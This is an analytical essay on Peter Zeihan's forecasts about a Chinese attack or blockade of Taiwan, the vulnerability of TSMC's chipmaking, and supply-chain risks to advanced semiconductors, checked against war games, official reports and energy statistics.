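# Peter Zeihan on Taiwan, TSMC and what a war over the island would do to chips

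## Who Peter Zeihan is and why Taiwan's chip factories matter to his forecasts

Peter Zeihan (born 1973) is an American geopolitical analyst and author who uses geography, population and access to trade to forecast how countries will fare. His best-known predictions are that the United States will stop protecting world commerce and that China will collapse as a result. Both matter for Taiwan, a self-governing island of about 23 million people that China claims. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips there, including nearly all of those used to train artificial intelligence. Many analysts fear that a war would cut off the supply. Zeihan thinks that starting a war would destroy China, and that the world will lose the chips even without one.

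### Career

Zeihan studied political science in Missouri and Asian studies in New Zealand. According to NSI's *Zeihan Biography* (2022), he worked for the US State Department in Australia and in Washington think tanks, and helped develop the analytical models of Stratfor, a private intelligence company in Texas. He spent twelve years at Stratfor, and his publisher, Hachette Book Group, says he was Vice President of Analysis there. In 2012 he left to found Zeihan on Geopolitics, a consultancy that sells forecasts to clients including energy companies and financial institutions. He set out his forecasts in *The Accidental Superpower* (2014) and extended them in *The Absent Superpower* (2017). He then published *Disunited Nations* (2020) and *The End of the World Is Just the Beginning* (2022), which became a bestseller.

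Most of his commentary on Taiwan, though, comes in podcast interviews and short videos, which he often records outdoors or in airports in answer to subscribers' questions. He speaks fast and rounds freely, and his figures change between recordings, so the date of a remark matters. He is also a generalist. He calls himself "a nonmilitary guy" in a video on drones, and he is an outsider to the chip industry.

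### Geography, ageing and the end of protected trade

Zeihan's books start from what he calls the balance of transport, the idea that a country does well when goods move cheaply inside it and armies struggle to get in. A reader's review of *The Accidental Superpower* on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives the figures he relies on. Moving a container one mile by water costs 17 cents, against $2.40 by lorry on an American highway, and the United States has 14,650 miles of navigable river while China has about 2,000. He thinks China's position at sea is even worse, because its oil imports pass countries whose navies could stop them, its fleet cannot safely fight beyond the range of land-based aircraft, and Japan, Taiwan and other unfriendly islands lie just off its coast.

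He also points to ageing. Children provide labour on a farm but are an expense in a city flat, so birth rates fall as countries urbanise. China urbanised faster than any country before it and also had the one-child policy. Zeihan expects it to run short of workers, taxpayers and consumers at about the same time. In June 2025, he said on The Prof G Pod, the podcast of the business professor Scott Galloway, that more Chinese people were over 53 than under it. Official statistics describe a much younger country, but Zeihan says they are false. In PowerfulJRE's *China Has 10 Years Left, Says Geopolitical Analyst Peter Zaihan*, a clip from an early 2023 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, he said that China had overcounted its people by more than 100 million, all of them born since the one-child policy began. His premise is hard to test because he rejects the official figures that could be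 used to check it.

His third premise is deglobalisation, the breakdown of secure worldwide trade. Zeihan traces that trade to the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, best known for creating the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. In his view, it was part of a strategic bargain in which the United States opened its market to its allies and guarded everyone's shipping, and the allies sided with it against the Soviet Union. He thinks Washington has little reason to maintain the arrangement now that the Soviet Union is gone and American shale is replacing foreign oil.

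Zeihan has changed his mind about why the United States will stop protecting trade. He told the investment bank William Blair (2022) that the US Navy, by then organised around carrier groups, might be unable to keep doing so even if it wanted to. But until the war with Iran in 2026, he mainly expected the US to stop by choice. That August, on the interview podcast The Jordan Harbinger Show, he said he had always expected the Americans to leave the Eastern Hemisphere voluntarily, but that they were now being forced out because they had fired about half of their Patriot interceptor missiles.

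The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten doubted that other governments would passively accept all this, since countries that face war and poverty if trade fails have strong reasons to keep it going among themselves. This matters for Taiwan because Zeihan's chip forecast depends on the Americans no longer guarding trade and on nobody else doing enough to replace them.

### Forecasting China's collapse since 2010

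Zeihan's confidence about Taiwan rests heavily on his belief that China is close to collapse, and his record on this goes back more than sixteen years. He contributed to Stratfor's outlook for 2010 to 2020, which the company's own list, *Decade Forecasts*, dates to 21 January 2010. The outlook predicted "the economic collapse of China in this coming decade".

Two months later, Zeihan (2010) explained the reasoning in *Dissecting the Chinese Miracle*. Chinese state banks lent the savings of nearly a billion workers at below-market rates to firms with ties to the state. Those firms pursued employment and market share and paid little attention to profit, so bad loans piled up. Chinese households bought too little to absorb what the firms made, which left the country dependent on exports. Trade came to 36 per cent of its economy, against about 15 per cent for Japan. The system therefore relied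 on an open American market, which Washington could close "with the flick of a pen". The article is more careful than the January forecast in places. Zeihan wrote that Stratfor had once thought internal weakness alone would doom China but was no longer sure. Yet he finished by describing a race between China's own imbalances and American trade policy to see which would "smash China first".

China had not collapsed by the end of the decade. Stratfor's *Decade Forecast 2015 2025* (2015), published after Zeihan left, contains a partial admission: "We predicted China's weakness too early", but the same passage lists China's decline among the company's successes.

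Zeihan has kept predicting China's collapse but has changed the date. *The Accidental Superpower* put it within a fifteen-year window that ends in 2029. In early 2023 he told Rogan that China had ten years "at most", and a few minutes later that it would go "this decade for certain", which is an earlier deadline. On The Prof G Pod in 2025 he predicted that China would cease to be a unified industrial state within the decade. He explained that before Donald Trump returned to office he would have said about eight years, and that an aggressive American trade policy would make it a lot less. In August 2026 he called the Chinese "doomed" and "on borrowed time" but didn't name a year.

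The cause Zeihan gives has changed along with the date. In 2010 it was bad loans and American protectionism. In the recent interviews it is mostly ageing, together with China's need to import food and energy. The change matters because the United States has since carried out a fair part of the 2010 scenario, with tariffs under Trump and technology controls under Joe Biden. China withstood them and, by Zeihan's own account on The Jordan Harbinger Show, still processes about 80 per cent of the world's steel, copper, lithium and cobalt. His demographic argument could still be right, and the later deadlines have not yet passed. But he has been so early about China before that his next date deserves somewhat less confidence.

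His critics mostly accept that the problems he points to exist. In 2023 the economics channel Money & Macro reviewed his argument about China and found that the country did have problems with debt, ageing and energy, but that he had overstated them or picked them selectively and left out what Beijing was doing about them. Other reviewers call him deterministic because he treats maps and birth rates as if they determine what governments will do. Galloway introduced him to listeners as a man with provocative predictions, "many of which are wrong". Astral Codex Ten objects that Zeihan often lists several things that could bring a country down without saying which one will, which makes it easier for him to be right.

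Zeihan has admitted some mistakes. In the 2023 edition of *The Accidental Superpower*, he graded his earlier predictions and conceded that he had overrated Russia's army and underrated how much Canadian identity would matter in Alberta. He has also said TSMC's new factory in Arizona is going better than he expected. In August 2026 he said he had backed away from many of his predictions because the "bedrock" that lets anyone project forward had cracked, but he did not withdraw his prediction that China would collapse.

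### From design to finished chip

Chips matter to Zeihan's forecasts because making them takes an enormous amount of cross-border trade. In *Nvidia Purchases $5 Billion of Intel Stock*, Zeihan explains that the process starts when a customer such as Google or Apple wants a chip that performs in a certain way. The customer goes to a design firm such as Nvidia, which owns no chip factory. A new high-end design can take two years. The designers then bring it to a manufacturer such as TSMC or Intel, and together they turn it into a book of instructions several thousand pages long.

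Meanwhile other companies prepare the silicon. They purify it, melt it, dip in a small seed crystal and slowly pull it up over several days, so that the silicon hardens around the seed into one large cylinder. They slice the cylinder into thin discs, called wafers, and sell these to the factory, or fab.

The central step inside the fab is lithography, or printing with light. A machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Chemicals wash away part of the coating, and the fab then etches the bare surface or dopes it, adding atoms of another element to change how the silicon conducts electricity. After baking, the wafer goes through the process again for the next layer. Zeihan says this takes around 90 rounds and a few months. A flaw in any round can spoil some of the chips on the wafer, so manufacturers compete on yield, the share of chips that work. Finally, technicians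 cut up the wafer, test the chips and package them, fixing each in a housing with electrical contacts so that it can go onto a circuit board.

TSMC handles the middle of this sequence, making chips to other companies' designs and selling none of its own. Intel used to be ahead, but it was slow to adopt the newest kind of lithography, and TSMC overtook it within a few years. Zeihan thinks fabs are essential but overrated. He says more of the skill and money is in design, most of which happens in the United States. He counts about 9,000 companies in the supply chain for advanced chips, so he thinks keeping Taiwan safe would not be enough to keep the chips coming.

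### Lithography, nodes and where "advanced" begins

The kind of light limits how fine a pattern a machine can print. As a rule of thumb, the smallest feature is

$$k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ (numerical aperture) is the range of angles over which the optics gather it, and $k_1$ stands for everything else that engineers can tune. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5, about a fourteenth of that. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells them, and the United States and its allies keep them out of China.

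A fab without EUV can still print finer patterns than a single DUV exposure allows. It splits the pattern over several exposures and lines each one up with the last, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, has sold a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made on DUV machines. In November 2024, Zeihan fairly described the chip as expensive and power-hungry. But its existence is hard to reconcile with his claim to Rogan less than two years earlier that China had not really advanced technologically in fifteen years.

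The "7 nanometres" here is the name of a node, a generation of manufacturing technology. The number once matched a real dimension on the chip but has long been just a label, although Zeihan told Harbinger that it is the size of the transistors. A smaller number still means a newer generation, with more transistors in the same area.

Zeihan's threshold for "advanced" chips varies. In November 2024 he put the start of high-quality chips at 10 nanometres. More often he uses 7, roughly where fabs switch from DUV to EUV. In a 2025 video on AI in warfare, he put the cutting edge at 3 and below. TSMC's first Arizona plant works at 4 nanometres. In the earlier videos, Zeihan said its chips were probably not the kind that go into an AI server farm, but in August 2026 he listed 4 nanometres among the nodes that AI chips use. By the later definition, the United States already has a TSMC plant producing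 at an AI-grade node.

### Taiwan's share of the world's chips

Harbinger suggested to Zeihan that about 90 per cent of the world's semiconductors come from Taiwan. Zeihan corrected him, saying the island makes less than 5 per cent of all chips. The 90 per cent is Taiwan's share of processors, the chips that do the calculating, at nodes from 1 to 7 nanometres. The figure excludes memory chips, which every AI server also needs, and the older, simpler chips in most cars and appliances.

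A figure of 99 per cent also circulates. Eyck Freymann, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, used it in *Uniting America's National Powers to Prevent a War Over Taiwan*, a 2026 podcast from the Freeman Spogli Institute. He said Taiwan makes 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips and 99 per cent of the cutting-edge Nvidia chips that train AI models. The higher figure covers one company's best products for one purpose, so it is a poor guide to Taiwan's share of chips for phones and laptops or of other firms' processors.

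Both men were speaking in conversation, and neither named a dataset or said whether he was counting chips, factory capacity or sales. The choice of measure could change the 5 per cent figure a lot, because one AI processor sells for thousands of times the price of a simple chip. Zeihan also sometimes gives the 90 per cent as TSMC's share, which is no longer quite the same as Taiwan's because the company now manufactures in Arizona too. It is still safe to say, roughly, that Taiwan makes a small part of the world's chips and nearly all of those that AI developers most want.

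Zeihan worries little about a Chinese attack on Taiwan because he thinks it would ruin China, though he concedes that Xi Jinping may be too isolated to see this. He expects the world to lose its advanced chips even without an attack, when the trade needed to make them breaks down.

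## Whether China could take or blockade Taiwan, and how likely Zeihan thinks it is

Zeihan's fullest account of a Chinese attack is *What Would a Conflict in Taiwan Look Like?* (2025), his answer to a subscriber's question about recent war games. He argues that the crossing would go badly for China and that winning would be worse, because a few foreign warships could then cut off its oil and cause industrial collapse and famine. He relies mostly on the oil argument, although the evidence that the crossing would be disastrous is much stronger.

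### Crossing the strait

China would first have to gather troops on its coast, match them with their equipment and load them onto ships bound for the few places on Taiwan where they could land safely. Zeihan thinks this would take weeks or months, which would give other countries time to act. The force would then cross more than 100 miles of often stormy water (closer to 80 at the narrowest point), mostly in civilian ships and under fire. He describes the plan as shoving a million people into boats. On The Jordan Harbinger Show in August 2026, he said a landing would easily kill half a million people.

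The US Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) supports Zeihan's view that China is short of ships. China almost certainly cannot carry a large assault force with its military ships and aircraft, and it shows no sign of adding many landing ships. Its navy trains with civilian ferries, perhaps to fill the gap. The department says China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, though its leaders are still unsure they could seize the island while holding off the Americans.

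In March 2026, US intelligence agencies concluded that China does not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and has no fixed timetable for unification, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). They also think Chinese officials know that a landing could easily fail. Yang's CNN report, *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan*, adds that the agencies consider the risk of failure especially high if the United States intervenes.

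Zeihan's argument about warning time is weaker. The US Department of Defense says Chinese forces opposite Taiwan can already challenge the island by air, land and sea "with minimal warning". They held 38 joint air and naval patrols around it in 2024, so the early stages of an attack might look like another drill. Missile strikes or a blockade would not need the slow build-up he describes, though a full landing still would.

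The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran 24 war games of a Chinese invasion in 2026 for *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023). The runs varied factors such as how quickly the United States joined in and how much Japan helped. China won when Taiwan fought alone, but in most runs the defenders stopped the invasion, losing dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. China lost the core of its amphibious force, and the defenders captured tens of thousands of its soldiers. Those losses are ruinous, but far below half a million dead.

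The success of a crossing therefore depends more on American intervention than Zeihan suggests. He says Joe Biden and Donald Trump both made clear that the United States would fight. Biden said so several times, but Trump declined to commit when reporters asked him in February 2025.

Zeihan also suggests that Taiwan could use the warning time to build a few crude nuclear weapons, since it has long had nuclear power. This seems unlikely in weeks or months, because Taiwan would have to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, which power stations are not equipped to do, and then make a working bomb without inspectors or Chinese intelligence noticing. Taiwan once had a weapons programme, which the United States forced it to abandon in 1988. Trying to restart it could give China a reason to attack sooner.

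### Cutting off China's oil and food

Zeihan then supposes that the landing succeeds and the Americans stay out of the fighting. He says China's navy lacks range, so a few hostile warships near the Strait of Malacca, between Malaysia and Indonesia, could cut off two thirds of China's energy. Strikes on pipelines would cut off more. He thinks China would then run out of the fuel and food it needs to keep its population alive.

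Zeihan's central statistic changes from one recording to another. In 2025, and again in August 2026, he said China imports 80 per cent of its energy. In a spring 2026 video, *Is Now a Good Time for China to Invade Taiwan?*, he said it imports 80 per cent of its crude oil, three quarters of that from the Persian Gulf. These are very different claims, because oil supplies less than a fifth of China's energy.

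The claim about crude is roughly right. Official Chinese figures for 2024 show imports of about 11 million barrels a day and domestic production of a little over 4 million, so a bit over 70 per cent was imported. The Gulf supplies nearer half of those imports than three quarters. The claim about total energy is badly wrong. China used energy equivalent to about 6 billion tonnes of coal that year and produced about 5 billion of it at home, so it imported roughly a sixth. More than half of the total was coal, most of it from Chinese mines. Zeihan distrusts Chinese statistics, but exporters and tanker-tracking firms keep their own records of the oil, and coal imports large enough to make his 80 per cent figure correct would be hard to hide.

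A cut-off would therefore leave most of China's power stations running but would hit lorries, ships, aircraft and the chemical industry. Zeihan told Harbinger that petrochemicals would probably fail first, because Asian plants make them from oil while American ones mostly use natural gas. He says the switch to electric vehicles and other fuels has saved China less than a million barrels of oil a day, out of about 14 million.

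China could also hold out for longer than he implies. Its own wells and the pipelines from Russia and Kazakhstan supply about a third of the oil it normally uses. Estimates from before the Iran war put its stored crude at more than a billion barrels, enough to replace all its imports for about three months without rationing, and for much longer if the government reserved fuel for farms, freight and the army. Bombing the pipelines would mean attacking the territory of China or its suppliers, a far bigger step than stopping a tanker. Stopping tankers is also complicated, because oil for Japan and South Korea takes many of the same routes and a cargo can be resold at sea.

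The predicted famine is the weakest part of Zeihan's argument. He said in about 2023 that it would kill half of China's population in a couple of years, and by spring 2026 he had shortened this to one year. He bases the prediction on the claim that China imports three quarters or more of what it needs to grow its food. But China makes its own nitrogen fertiliser, largely from coal, and normally exports phosphates. It grows most of its own rice and wheat and holds very large grain reserves. It does import much of its potash and more than four fifths of its soybeans, which mostly feed pigs and poultry. Losing these imports would make meat scarce and cut harvests over time. A diesel shortage would make both problems worse, but the effects would still fall far short of starving half the population within a year.

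The threat to China's oil may still deter Beijing, even if its leaders expect a severe depression rather than the end of the country. But Zeihan treats the deterrent as close to automatic because he thinks losing the oil would destroy China. If the damage were smaller and slower, Chinese leaders might gamble that foreign governments would give up first.

### A Chinese blockade of Taiwan

Zeihan says much less about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which he does not discuss in the 2025 account. When Harbinger asked him about it in August 2026, he mostly made fun of China's drills. He said China's plan is to put its new aircraft carrier south-east of Taiwan, out of reach of air support from the mainland, where even the Philippines could sink it. When Harbinger suggested that Zeihan thought a blockade was impossible, Zeihan replied that China could "devastate Taiwan", but that Taiwan on its own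 could set China's military back 20 years.

The carrier is a poor test of whether a blockade would work. Taiwan's three main liquefied natural gas terminals and a major coal port are on its west coast, facing China and within range of Chinese missiles, according to a report covered by Fox News. The US Department of Defense expects any blockade to combine ships and aircraft with missile strikes and cyberattacks, and to last for weeks or months. China rehearsed one in October 2024, when 111 of its aircraft crossed the middle of the strait in a single day and its coastguard encircled the island for the first time.

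Taiwan is also far more exposed to a fuel cut-off than China is. Taiwan imports about 97 per cent of its energy and 70 per cent of its food, according to CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*. Gas is the most urgent problem because it is hard to store. The Strategist, a publication of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, quotes CSIS analysts who found that gas would run out in about 10 days, coal in seven weeks and oil in 20 weeks. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Geopolitics, Energy and This Moment* gives similar stocks for 2022, with 11 days of gas and 39 days of coal.

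Those findings come from 26 games about a blockade in 2028. As the designers explained in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), each game could run for 20 turns, each representing a week. A model calculated which merchant ships were available, how many got through and how much electricity Taiwan could make from their cargo. In most games the organisers fixed how far each side would escalate, from coastguard boardings up to strikes on Japan and mainland China. In five, the players chose for themselves, and some found a way to stop while others ended up in a very violent war.

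With no imports, Taiwan's electricity fell to 20 per cent of normal by the ninth week, enough only for emergency services. Food was not a problem even after six months. In one game, American and Taiwanese warships escorted convoys from Japan's southern islands while China attacked them at sea. Electricity dropped to 35 per cent but recovered fully by the end of the 20 weeks. The convoys lost more than a hundred merchant ships, and both sides lost dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft. The designers concluded that Taiwan could not hold out alone, and that even with American convoys it would struggle to maintain its electricity supply if China bombed the power grid.

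China could therefore stop the chip factories without landing troops. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, stops at 20 per cent of normal electricity. Taiwan's leaders might have to choose between hospitals and chipmakers before power fell that low. Craig Singleton and Mark Montgomery, who wrote the report that Fox News covered, think a blockade could force that choice by halving the island's power within weeks.

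Cancian and Heginbotham conclude in *Lights Out?*, the study based on the games, that a blockade would still be neither cheap nor low-risk for China, because the pressure to escalate is hard to contain. China could try to reduce the danger by calling the operation a quarantine. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said at the CSIS launch that a blockade is legally an act of war while a quarantine is not. Since Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory, it could present ship inspections as ordinary law enforcement.

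Zeihan's deterrent is poorly suited to this case. Foreign governments might agree to cut off China's oil if its army landed on Taiwan, but they would find it harder to agree over a few coastguard boardings, when their own ships could go round. Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities told the same CSIS panel that a coalition against a blockade would be hard to build because many countries would not see it as a threat to their survival.

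### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan hope that its chip industry protects it. According to the "silicon shield" argument, the United States would fight to keep the chips coming, and China would not risk destroying factories whose products it also needs.

Asked why Taiwan would weaken its own protection by helping to build factories in the United States, Zeihan replied that the chips did not really guarantee American protection, because a war would also knock out suppliers elsewhere in East Asia whatever the Americans did. This is a good reason to doubt that intervention would protect the chip supply. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a president would intervene, since presidents may not share his view of the supply chain and have other reasons to defend Taiwan.

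The Chinese half of the argument is also disputed. *Xi Jinping's Taiwan Dashboard*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, counts Taiwan's chip industry among the reasons for China to act sooner. China has lost access to the best chips, so seizing the factories looks more attractive now than it may later. TSMC strengthened this incentive in November 2024, when it stopped taking Chinese orders for chips at 7 nanometres and below. China also loses less if a war destroys factories whose chips it can no longer buy. Zeihan argues that China could not run the factories after capturing them, but this deters an attack only if China's leader, Xi Jinping, believes it.

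### How his odds have changed since 2022

Zeihan has never been very worried about an invasion, but his reasons have changed. In May 2022 he argued that three months of war in Ukraine had disproved almost every assumption behind a Chinese attack. Taiwan News summarised three of these assumptions, which were that China could win quickly, that the Russian weapons it had bought were reliable, and that it could live with sanctions. In mid-2023, after the United States and Taiwan agreed on a trade initiative, he was less sure. He wrote that he could see an invasion "going either way", though he found it hard to imagine Xi thinking it was a good idea.

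In a video from about the same time, he considered whether China might start a war to distract its people from a failing economy. He thought this unlikely, because the Communist Party controls public opinion well enough without one. But he allowed that Xi might miscalculate his way into a war, having frightened his advisers out of telling him anything. He also allowed that the party might decide China was going to collapse anyway and start a war so that it could blame the collapse on the fighting and stay in power afterwards.

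The second possibility is a problem for Zeihan's argument. He thinks the threat of collapse deters China from moving against Taiwan, but he also believes China will collapse within about a decade whatever it does. If Chinese leaders came to agree with him, the threat would lose most of its deterrent effect, so his confidence about Taiwan depends on their being less pessimistic about China than he is.

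In 2025 Zeihan said that if China were going to try something, it would probably do so in the next decade, but he did not expect an attack. Asked whether he worried about Taiwan, he said "Not really."

By spring 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, and Zeihan thought China had a local advantage. American forces were out of position and had fired about half of their deployable long-range munitions, which he expected to take five to ten years to replace. But the war had also put a large American fleet next to the Gulf, the source of much of China's oil, so he still expected the threat to that oil to prevent an attack. He could imagine an invasion succeeding only if Washington decided to stay out, which he called "strategically idiotic" but could not rule out.

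In August he again would not rule out an attack, and he put more weight on Xi's purges. He told Harbinger that China's top military body was down to two people, Xi and "an inquisitor", and that Xi might no longer know what he didn't know. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) also describes a leadership crisis in the Chinese military, after the party accused its highest-ranking general of serious violations in January, but concludes that China may be losing both the ability to attack and its sense of urgency. Zeihan is more pessimistic because he thinks purged armies become "dangerously obedient".

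Zeihan gives no percentage for any of these judgements. Some people close to events were more alarmed than he was. Kapper (2026), in *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?*, relays an Axios report that some of Trump's advisers left his meeting with Xi fearing a move on Taiwan within five years.

### Who would cut off the oil?

Zeihan's two positions from 2026 are hard to reconcile. In spring he thought the US Navy controlled China's oil supply, and that this was Beijing's main reason to hold back. By August he thought the Americans were being forced out of the Eastern Hemisphere, and he told Harbinger that Trump would probably leave the Strait of Hormuz, the way out of the Gulf, in Iranian hands. The fleet that was supposed to deter China would then be gone.

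Zeihan replies that China's neighbours could stop the tankers. He listed nine of them, including India, Japan, Australia and Vietnam, and said they could "end China in a couple of days" if they wanted to. Some of them clearly have the means, but they may not be willing. In the same interview, Zeihan himself said that Australia depends on China for much of its refined fuel. If Australia closed the Strait of Malacca to Chinese oil, it could run short of petrol and diesel.

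Zeihan probably overstates the American retreat as well. Turning back tankers takes far fewer missiles than defeating an invasion fleet, so the United States could run short of munitions and still threaten China's oil from a distance. The shortage matters more in the strait, because American forces in the 2023 invasion games typically used up their long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week. Harbinger suggested that the shortage was mainly in interceptors and that plenty of anti-ship missiles were left. If Harbinger is right, the Iran war has weakened America's ability to defend its bases more than its ability to sink Chinese transports.

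Yoder (2026), in *The War in Iran and Cross-Strait Stability*, agrees with Zeihan that an attack is still unlikely, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks waiting favors China, because a weaker United States threatens Beijing less and makes peaceful unification more plausible later. China therefore has little reason to risk an attack now. On this view, the danger would grow if China started to decline, which Zeihan says is already happening.

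The Gulf crisis was also a test of how fast an oil shortage would break China, though only a partial one because some Gulf oil was still getting out. In spring Zeihan expected catastrophic effects on many countries by June and especially July. In August, five months into the largest oil disruption on record, he said that 10 to 13 million barrels a day were still missing from the world market, that China was suffering most, and that he was surprised not to have seen a price shock. He pointed out that China had stopped publishing data on its reserves, so the damage may have been worse than it looked. But China was still functioning, which makes a collapse within a year look less certain than he claims.

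## Why Zeihan says a war would end advanced chip production

Zeihan is much less worried about Taiwan itself than about its chips. In his 2025 account of a Chinese attack, he asked himself whether semiconductors were safe and answered "Absolutely not." He gives three reasons. China could not run Taiwan's fabs if it captured them. American help would not save production, because a war would also stop suppliers elsewhere in East Asia. And chipmaking depends on so many irreplaceable companies that production could end even without a war. He is mostly right about captured fabs, but his case for a peacetime collapse is much weaker, and his wider forecast depends on it.

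### Running a captured fab

In September 2023, Zeihan said that even if China took Taiwan within weeks and did little damage, it would gain nothing from the fabs, because China's own chip industry relies on foreign equipment, software and personnel. He thought any country that seized the fabs would need at least a decade to operate them, and China a lot longer. In November 2024, he added that China cannot make or maintain DUV or EUV lithography machines.

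Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, reached much the same conclusion, telling CNN in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force". *After Israel and Ukraine, Taiwan business leaders fear Taipei-Beijing tensions* (Hunter, 2023) reports his explanation that the fabs need a real-time connection with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Liu had an obvious interest in saying this, since it gives China one less reason to attack. But Chris Miller, who wrote the history *Chip War*, agrees that it would be "extraordinarily difficult" to keep the fabs going without imported spare parts, gases and chemicals. In ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, a 2022 podcast discussion, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that ASML's engineers work next to TSMC's fabs, and doubted that ASML would keep sending them after an invasion.

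Zeihan underestimates China's own industry, though. SMIC, the largest Chinese chipmaker, made the 7-nanometre chip in Huawei's phone. Some of its leaders did come from Taiwan, including its co-chief executive, Liang Mong-song, who used to work for TSMC. But in October 2022 the United States barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese fabs, and the fabs kept running. China also makes some older types of lithography machines and had an EUV prototype by 2025, though it had not yet made a working chip with it. Chinese engineers would probably understand much of what they found in a TSMC fab, but they would lack the parts, the chemicals and the people who normally run it.

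This makes the ten-year estimate hard to interpret. An undamaged fab might restart within months if TSMC's staff and suppliers cooperated, but a decade could be too short if they refused.

Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, describe how China might get that cooperation. In their 2027 scenario, Chinese forces hold live-fire exercises around Taiwan for months but promise safe passage to supplies for the fabs and their power stations. TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state-backed firms then offer to buy 51 per cent of the company, and Beijing promises to protect traffic to the island if Taiwan accepts. Foreign suppliers might go on serving the new owner, because cutting off TSMC would badly hurt their own economies. Collins and Erickson consider this unlikely, and point out that Taiwanese engineers could ruin the fabs' output just by working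 less carefully. Still, Zeihan's argument about an army seizing the fabs does not rule out a forced sale.

### Suppliers elsewhere in East Asia

In a September 2024 video for Zeihan on Geopolitics, Zeihan doubted that American intervention would save chip production, but he didn't explain how a war would stop the other East Asian suppliers. He may have been thinking of Japanese companies, which make most of the light-sensitive coatings and many of the wafers and specialty chemicals, and South Korean companies, which make most of the high-end memory that AI processors need. A war could interrupt their shipping, and China could stop exporting the materials it refines for them.

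But disruption would not necessarily mean a complete halt. Japan has ports on its Pacific coast, far from the strait, and Chinese commanders would have more urgent targets than chemical plants, such as the air bases American aircraft use. Intervention could also determine how long Taiwan's fabs stayed idle. In one of the CSIS blockade games, escorted convoys eventually restored the island's electricity. Zeihan may be right that nobody could keep the fabs running in the first months of a war, but those months are a small part of the decade or more of lost production he predicts.

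### Blockade, occupation and damage

The length of the shutdown would depend heavily on what happened to the fabs. A blockade could leave them intact but without power, chemicals or a way to export. TSMC would probably lose many of the wafers it was processing, since each takes months to finish. It would also have to clean and recalibrate its machines before starting again. When a winter storm cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the company needed more than a month to return to normal. TSMC would need longer after a long blockade, but it would still have its machines and most of its engineers.

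Bombing or sabotage would be far worse, because ASML ships only a few dozen EUV machines a year and TSMC owns more of them than any other company. The United States might destroy the fabs itself. Hunter describes a 2021 paper in a US Army War College journal that proposed threatening to do this, to give China less reason to invade. A reply in the next issue objected that Washington would be telling its partners it was ready to blow up the industry that makes them economically important. Breckenfeld thinks the engineers would be harder to replace than the buildings, and says retraining such a workforce would take a generation.

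Estimates of the economic loss cover more than chips. Hunter cites a $2 trillion estimate for a blockade from the Rhodium Group, a research firm. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output, and that a blockade would cost about half as much. These figures include other lost trade and, for a war, destruction and sanctions, so they are a poor measure of the loss from missing chips alone. For a rough comparison, ChinaTalk cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that a 20 per cent shortage of chips during the pandemic took between half a percentage point and one point off economic growth.

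Estimates of the rebuilding time vary even more. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association calculated in 2021 that replacing Taiwan's contract chipmaking would take at least three years and $350 billion. ChinaTalk's introduction says it would cost trillions of dollars and that world production would fall back to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. That seems too bleak for chips as a whole, because most of the world's fabs are outside Taiwan. Zeihan on Geopolitics' *So, what keeps me up at night?*, written during the pandemic, said only that rebuilding in the United States would take "years". By 2025, Zeihan was estimating 15 to 20 years, and probably longer now that China was declining and Trump was back in office.

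The three-year estimate assumes that builders can buy the machines and find people who know how to use them. Zeihan assumes the companies that make the machines will have broken down too. If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs but left ASML and the Japanese suppliers working, a reasonable guess is that replacing most of the lost output would take five to ten years.

### Counting single points of failure

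Zeihan's longer estimate therefore depends on his claim that the supply chain has thousands of single points of failure. He most often cites 9,000 companies, about half of which make one product for one customer. His other numbers vary. In his 2025 video on AI in warfare, he said that advanced chips take about 30,000 steps. *Where Would I Put a US Semiconductor Fab?*, from around the end of that year, gives 100,000 steps and 30,000 moving pieces. In January 2026 he repeated the 100,000 steps but used 30,000 for the number of pieces in a car. A March 2024 Zeihan on Geopolitics post mentions only "dozens" of highly specialised companies.

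He gives no source for any of these figures. ASML says one EUV machine has about 100,000 parts, and carmakers often say a car has 30,000, so he may have used numbers that describe something else. The 9,000 figure is at least plausible, since one large chipmaker can have thousands of suppliers.

He also says that after a breakdown Intel would have to replace 3,000 steps and TSMC 4,500. Both figures probably come from the same unsourced count of 9,000, because TSMC's is exactly half of it and Intel's is a third lower than TSMC's, which is roughly how much less exposed he thinks Intel is.

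In any case, a company with one product and one customer is not always a single point of failure. The customer may have stock, or another company may be able to make the part. Suppose there really were $n$ irreplaceable suppliers, each with an independent chance $p$ of failing badly in a given year. The chance of getting through the year without a stoppage would be

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each of 4,500 suppliers had a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given year, the chance that none would fail is about 1 per cent. If production of advanced chips needed every supplier, it would have stopped nearly every year. It hasn't, so most of these companies must be replaceable, or their customers must hold enough stock to wait while they recover.

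A few suppliers are irreplaceable for now, including ASML and Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines. Zeihan is right to worry about them, but his claim that "we can't do EUV at all" if any part of ASML's supply chain breaks is too strong, because fabs that already have the machines could keep using them until they ran out of spare parts.

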